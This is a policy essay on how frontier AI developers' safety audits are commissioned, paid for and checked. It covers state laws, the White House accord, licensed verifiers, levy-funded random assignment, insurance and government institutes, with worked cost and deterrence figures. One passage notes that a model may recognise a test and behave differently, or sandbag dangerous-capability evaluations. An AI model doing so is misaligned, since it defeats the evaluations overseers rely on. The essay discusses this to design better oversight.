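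Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If each missed audit counted as one violation, a developer that refused an annual audit for five years would pay at most $13 million. That is little for a company that spends billions on computing, though the publicity might do it more damage. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, which creates no private right to sue, so people harmed by a badly audited model would need another legal basis for a claim.

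The Act also protects employees who report violations in good faith. This could matter a great deal for the audits, because an employee who was told to withhold a document could report something the auditor might never discover.

### California, Connecticut and Congress

California enacted two laws on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, had seemed dead to some commentators in August. It concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general designate IVOs and given the developers they certified a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Legislators later amended the bill several times.

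A legal defence of this kind would give developers a reason to want a certificate even if nobody trusted the IVO that issued it, much as borrowers needed credit ratings because regulations relied on them. The IVO would then have less reason to protect its reputation with the public, and the state's willingness to withdraw the IVO's designation would matter more.

The other law, AB 1405, concerns AI auditors. Its 2025 version would have required them to enrol with a state agency, which would also have collected reports of misconduct. Enrolment does not test whether an auditor is competent, and New York's vehicle inspections show that inspectors can still be quite lenient even when they are licensed and regularly checked.

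Connecticut has opted for a pilot, which could produce evidence that a full scheme would not, provided the state planned for it from the start. For example, the state could choose some developers at random and have a second assessor repeat part of the first one's work. Without such a comparison, the pilot would show whether assessors can complete the job, but not whether their findings are reliable.

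The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June, included provisions on independent verification and protections for whistleblowers. Members of Congress introduced another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation, which President Trump still opposed.

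### The White House accord

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement, and on 29 September 2026 he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Under the accord, each company should have four layers: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

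The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

In early December the administration met the companies again, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on deadlines. Each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), which did not name any auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other deadlines. By the end of the year, the companies would also form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum internal standards for those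 controls and would aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. No deadline applies to the auditors' work.

The order of these steps is awkward because a company will choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply. An auditor hired early could help make the standards stricter, but might then have to judge controls it had helped design. It could also agree to a contract before knowing how much work the job involves, as some consultants did in the Independent Foreclosure Review.

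Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define independence or specify who is qualified. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. The gap is real, although Avani Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind and would probably benefit from stricter entry rules for newer competitors.

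Desai also thinks that AI audits need two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, while traditional auditors know how to examine internal controls and weigh evidence. The AICPA, which represents American accountants, and the company AIUC have announced a service for AI agents that combines both by pairing a SOC 2 security report with quarterly technical tests. Frequent testing suits products that change so often, but it doesn't change who pays for the audit.

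The board committee, which receives the auditor's reports, is the accord's main protection for the auditor. The accord does not by itself let the committee choose the auditor, but the committee could do so, as board committees do for the financial audits of listed American companies. If the managers who run the controls also hire and dismiss the auditor, the committee may receive a softened report.

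### Who chooses, who reads and who checks

The table compares present practice with the three sets of rules or promises whose terms are clearest.

| | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Which ties are barred | Who receives the report | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluations | Developer | Developer, donors or a government | Depends on the evaluator's own policy | Developer; others if the contract allows | No regular outside check |
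| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Usually the developer | The evaluator must be independent | Developer and EU regulators | The Commission can evaluate the model itself |
| Illinois Act | Developer | Developer | Financial interest in the developer | Developer and state; the public gets a redacted version | The state receives the results; its fines fall on developers |
| White House accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | Not defined | Board committee | Not defined |

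In each case the developer picks its own evaluator, rather than being assigned one at random as in Gujarat. The cases differ mostly in what happens to the report afterwards.

A report that goes only to the board can help directors who want to know about a problem, but they also answer to shareholders, who may prefer a quick release. A state agency has less to lose from bad news, and it can compare reports on several developers. If one auditor found no faults at three companies while others found dozens at similar ones, the agency would at least know which audits to check. Public reports let more people make that comparison, but redactions may hide the details they need. The developer has an interest in extensive redactions, so someone who has read the full text should confirm that they are justified, as METR did.

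Checking the evaluators is the least developed part of all these schemes. According to LegiScan's summary, the Illinois Act includes requirements on access and keeping audit records. A reviewer could use those records to see which tests an auditor ran, what the developer refused to provide and how the conclusions changed between drafts. The review would have to happen fairly soon, while the developer could still supply the model version the auditor tested.

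## Payment and appointment designs for AI auditors

Most of the evidence on paid assessors comes from markets with hundreds or thousands of clients, where others can check an assessor's work by measuring the same emissions again or waiting to see whether a rated bond defaults. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and no agreed way to measure most of its dangers. Some of these differences increase the need for the older safeguards, while others make them harder to use.

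### What may not carry over to AI

Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often consider an auditor's independence threatened once a single client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor that worked equally for six AI developers would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each, so it could not meet either limit without other customers. This concentration makes it more important that developers do not choose and pay their own auditors. It would also make a simple cap on each client's share, like the one for American rating agencies, hard to apply.

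Qualified auditors are scarce too, and many AI experts own shares in developers or used to work for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and that its recent employees should do only narrow technical work under someone else's direction. A long cooling-off period might exclude too many people. The studies of credit analysts give little guidance on how long it should be, because they found bias towards future employers, not former ones. Scarcity also makes rotation and random assignment less effective, because both need several qualified firms.

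Developers could also influence auditors by controlling their access. An auditor in Gujarat needed little more than an instrument and permission to enter the factory, but an AI auditor may need the developer's computers, documents and staff for weeks. Even if a public fund paid the auditor, the developer could reward leniency with earlier access or more helpful engineers. Any new way of paying auditors would therefore need to be combined with a legal right of access and a record of what the auditor requested but did not get.

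The worst harms that AI auditors look for are rare and may take years to appear, if they ever do. An auditor that missed a serious danger could keep a clean record for a long time, so fear of scandal or a lawsuit would have little effect on its work. This strengthens the case for back-checks, because nothing else is likely to expose a false verdict soon.

A back-check requires a test that a second auditor can repeat. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence says she has to help define good performance for every job. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says that repeatable tests of AI agents are very difficult and that results are hard to compare across firms. Two honest auditors may therefore disagree because they tested different things. An auditor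 who helps the client set the standard can also be lenient by agreeing to an easy standard and then applying it accurately.

Finally, an AI model, unlike a chimney, may recognise a test and act differently during it. It may also do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A second team running the same test could then get the same wrong answer, so agreement between two auditors would be weak evidence that either was right. Changing who pays the auditor would not help, but records of how the model behaves in ordinary use might.

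### What a back-check could be

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with the same access could repeat an audit. The second team would need the same version of the model and a full description of the method, and it would have to allow for chance. Suppose a model succeeds at 10 per cent of 200 dangerous tasks in the first audit, and the second team tests it on 200 equally difficult ones. Chance alone would often make the two results differ by 3 percentage points, and occasionally by 6, but a gap of 15 points would need another explanation.

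Auditors could make such comparisons easier by registering their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. This would also stop them from switching to a more flattering measure later.

Some findings are judgements, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A supervisor could give the same evidence to a second auditor who has not seen the first one's conclusion. If the first auditor is regularly more favourable than others who read the same files, the supervisor has reason to investigate, even though no one can be certain which judgement is right.

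The supervisor could also plant a known flaw, such as by giving the auditor a test copy of a model with one safeguard switched off or a set of records with an incident report missing, and see whether the auditor reports it. Because the supervisor already knows the answer, the test does not require an agreed scale of danger. It can also separate good auditors from poor ones fairly quickly, because an auditor that catches only half of such flaws has about a 1 per cent chance of catching at least nine out of ten.

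Testing auditors with planted flaws also has weaknesses. A developer that plants the flaws could warn the auditor, so a government institute might have to plant them instead, on a secure copy of the system. Artificial flaws may be easier to find than real ones. An auditor who suspects that a flaw is artificial can also safely report it, while still keeping quiet about a real one that would embarrass the client. Planted flaws therefore test skill better than honesty, and repeated tests on the real system would still be necessary.

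### Developers choose a licensed verifier

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would set the results it wants, license several regulators that could achieve them, and withdraw the licence of any that failed. Each company would choose its regulator and could switch. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the clients.

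Hadfield and Clark argue that a market for private regulators would attract money and engineers to building better oversight tools, which governments are poorly placed to do. In their design, the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because all would have to meet the government's standard.

Fathom has developed a version of this idea in which the private regulators are independent verification organizations (IVOs). The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. An August article in Fortune (2026) argued for more independent checks on the grounds that outsiders cannot independently tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.

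In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that developers would look for the most lenient IVO and that competition would make IVOs more lenient. He compares them to the rating agencies before 2008. He adds that if a certificate also protected developers from lawsuits, they would do only what was necessary to get it. The government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but it would need enough expertise to question their technical judgements, and the reason for using IVOs was that it lacked that expertise.

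Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk of capture and agree that governments would need more experts of their own. They reply that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one another's cheating, and that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies.

This reply is more convincing for banks or hiring software than for frontier AI. With six developers, the government might have to supervise as many verifiers as there are developers. Hadfield and Clark say that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers. Their design also depends on the government measuring results, which it can do for car accidents but not for biological attacks that a good verifier prevented. In their biological weapons example, a panel of experts would have to judge whether a verifier's methods deserved high confidence.

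Evidence from vehicle inspections in Chile also points against this design, since stations passed more cars once drivers could go elsewhere. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* concedes part of the argument, saying that verification of catastrophic risks should be compulsory and that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory. Fathom says that it takes money from philanthropists but not from corporations.

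According to a summary by PRIA, a service that explains legislation, the FRONTIER Act would set conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and have Congress's audit agency monitor whether there are enough of them. Such rules could ban an IVO from owning shares in a developer or selling it consulting services. They could also require developers to disclose every IVO they approached, which would discourage opinion shopping. But an IVO would still know that it might lose one of its very few clients if it wrote a harsh report.

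### A public body assigns the auditors

The main alternative is for a public body to choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on all developers. Brundage and colleagues list levies and pooled funds among several options, and think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. They don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework also calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

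A levy could be equal for all developers or rise with the risk each one creates. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory fee for each large training run, based mainly on the computing power used. The fee would go to a public insurance programme for AI disasters, but a fund for auditors could use the same formula.

The best evidence for this design comes from Gujarat, although nobody there tested assignment alone. Critics of Senator Franken's amendment said that guaranteeing rating agencies a share of the work could make them careless. The same could happen with AI auditors, but the public body could give more work to firms that do well in back-checks. A random draw could also assign biology experts to examine a company's computer security, so the public body could divide each audit into specialities and draw only from firms qualified in each.

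### A worked example with six developers

The following figures are invented, but they show how the parts of such a scheme fit together:

- Six developers each have one audit a year. It has three parts: the model's dangerous abilities, the safeguards and security around it, and the company's records and decisions. Each part costs $4 million.
- Six firms are qualified for all three parts. A random draw gives each firm three parts, at three different developers.
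- Each part produces 20 main findings. Back-checkers repeat 20 per cent of them, at the original cost of $200,000 each.
- The public body that runs the scheme spends $3.6 million on its own staff.

The audits cost $72 million and the back-checks $14.4 million, so the levy has to raise $90 million a year, or $15 million per developer if all pay the same. If the six developers together spent $100 billion a year on computing, the levy would be 9 cents per $100 spent.

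Each firm earns $12 million from the scheme, a third of it from work at any one developer. If the firm earned another $12 million from other customers, that developer's share of its income would fall to a sixth, still above the usual limits. But the developer cannot take this money away, because the next draw does not depend on what the auditor found. The share of income therefore matters much less than it would if the developer hired the auditor.

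To find out when honesty pays, suppose that each firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from the scheme. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, its future profits are worth $20 million, and it would lose them all if the public body expelled it for a false finding. A developer can still offer favours worth $1 million, such as a promise of later work. Repeating a false finding exposes it half the time. The honesty condition then becomes:

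back-check rate × 50% × $20m > $1m

The back-check rate therefore has to be above 10 per cent. If the developer hired the auditor, an honest finding could also cost the audit firm a third of its future profits, about $6.7 million, so the rate would have to be far higher.

| Case | Gain from a false finding | Chance that a repeat exposes it | Back-check rate above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
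| Random assignment | $1m | 50% | 10% |
| Random assignment, with more side business on offer | $3m | 50% | 30% |
| Random assignment, but results are hard to repeat | $1m | 20% | 25% |
| Developer hires the auditor | $7.7m | 50% | 77% |

A rate of 20 per cent, as in Gujarat, would be enough in the first case but not in the others. The public body could get more from the same budget by rechecking every finding that might delay a model's release and only a sample of the rest. Widespread leniency is also easier to catch than a single false finding. At a back-check rate of 20 per cent, a firm that falsified five findings would have about a 41 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 10 per cent for a firm that falsified one.

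The punishment has to allow for honest disagreement. Back-checkers would repeat about 12 of each firm's findings a year. If a repeat wrongly contradicted an honest finding one time in 20, an honest firm would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one wrong contradiction every year. A rule that expelled firms after one contradiction would soon remove honest firms too. The public body would have to study the records of both tests before deciding that anyone had lied.

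### If only three firms qualify

With three firms, each would have to examine six parts every year, one at each developer. The draw would still decide which part a firm examined, but developers would know which firms to win over, and rotation between firms would be impossible.

The back-checks would also be less reliable. Unless a government institute did them, one of the other two firms would have to repeat the first firm's tests, knowing that the first firm would soon check its tests in turn. Each firm would have a reason to go easy on the others. Six firms could also agree to be lenient with each other, but three could do so much more easily.

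The threat of expulsion is the hardest part to preserve. Each firm would now make $4 million a year from the scheme, and its future profits would be worth $40 million. Because each firm has more to lose, honesty would in theory be more profitable than cheating at a back-check rate of only 5 per cent. But if the public body expelled one firm, the other two would have to do 50 per cent more work, and some audits might not take place. The firms would know this, so they might not believe the threat.

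If the worst realistic punishment were a one-year suspension, a firm would risk losing only $4 million, and the necessary back-check rate would rise to 50 per cent. A fine of $1 million would not be enough even if back-checkers rechecked every finding. The scheme would therefore need more firms, or a public team that could take over an expelled firm's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, which could increase the number of qualified auditors. The public body could also begin with narrower audits until more firms qualified.

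### Insurers commission the assessment

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Before setting a price, an insurer would examine a developer's models and safety practices or hire an independent evaluator to do so. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the customer if it charged too much. Policies would usually last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would prompt a new assessment. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires much knowledge of AI.

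There are precedents for insurers funding or carrying out safety checks. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted reliable information about electricity. Car insurers still fund an institute that tests vehicle safety. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers and bases its premiums partly on its own inspections, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Cristian Trout works for AIUC, which would probably benefit from a larger AI insurance market.

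Trout nevertheless warns that a poorly designed requirement could fail. If the law required only about $100 million of coverage and accepted any insurer, insurers might underprice their policies to win customers and collect data. The largest developers could insure themselves through subsidiaries they own, which would put no outsider's money at risk. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he explains that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from fire safety than one covering a single house. But a mutual would be owned by the companies it assesses, and each developer would want it to be strict with the others but might want easier treatment for itself.

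*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safety controls they describe. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such controls. Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks, including satellite launches, without data on past losses. They could charge more when a developer's systems were hard to examine, which would give the developer a reason to be open.

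That may work for moderately large accidents, but an insurer has little reason to worry about losses beyond its policy limit. Suppose it covers up to $1 billion, and a safety measure would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The measure would prevent an average of $90 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $900,000. If the disaster would instead cost $500 million, which is within the limit, the insurer would save as much as society did.

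Weil accepts that insurance alone can't deal with the most extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight. He also argues that many precautions against smaller accidents, such as better security and closer monitoring, reduce the larger risks too. He suggests making all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a disaster. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give them a financial reason to monitor one another.

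Evidence on private credit ratings shows that American life insurers benefited from grades that understated risks the insurers already knew about. A regulator should therefore not let an AI insurer's own assessment determine how much capital the insurer must hold.

### Government institutes test the models

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated, as in the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could do simpler tests and examine companies' management and security, under public supervision. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not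 measure how effective each arrangement was, so their comparison shows only what governments usually do.

A government institute does not need a developer's fees, but it may struggle to attract experts because developers pay much more. A public authority that cannot keep up may hand its work to the companies it oversees, as happened in aviation. Brundage and colleagues report that American regulators had delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

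Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The small number of frontier developers makes this more manageable. If each needed a permanent team of 25, six developers would require 150 people, not many more than the British institute's current technical staff. The institute would still have to pay them enough to stay.

The political pressure on such institutes is harder to remove. Institutes in several countries could test the same model and publish where their results differed, though developers might resist giving foreign governments deep access. An institute could also do the back-checks in a levy-funded scheme while private firms did the main audits. It would then need fewer staff and would not depend on the firms it was checking.

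### A supervisor for the auditors

Whoever conducts the audits, someone has to decide who is qualified and deal with bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. To protect it from capture, they suggest drawing on several sources of funding, including many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and having more than one government help appoint the board. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage's organisation, AVERI, has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives.

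Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers, peer review, published disciplinary decisions and regular checks of auditors' competence. It also suggests that auditors' contracts could let a supervisor see client information. This access matters because a supervisor that can read only the published report cannot tell what the auditor left out.

Unlike the PCAOB, the AI supervisor might also repeat some audits, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. That would be more expensive but would test whether a finding was right. Supervision would still be a poor substitute for independent appointment. In the worked example, the supervisor would have to repeat more than three quarters of the findings if developers kept hiring their own auditors.

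A developer's own audit team could make outside auditors' work easier, because it can follow every training run and hear about problems that someone visiting once a year would miss. Brundage and colleagues do not consider such a team independent enough to give credible assurance on its own, and Boeing's experience supports this view. Some Boeing employees represented the aviation regulator inside the company. In internal surveys, 39 per cent reported undue pressure from managers and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

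The internal team would be most useful if it kept a complete log of tests, incidents and overruled objections, and the outside auditor chose which entries to investigate. The auditor could also interview staff or search the developer's systems directly to find incidents missing from the log. If the auditor relied on the internal team's summary instead, it would be in much the same position as the expert panel at Brumadinho.
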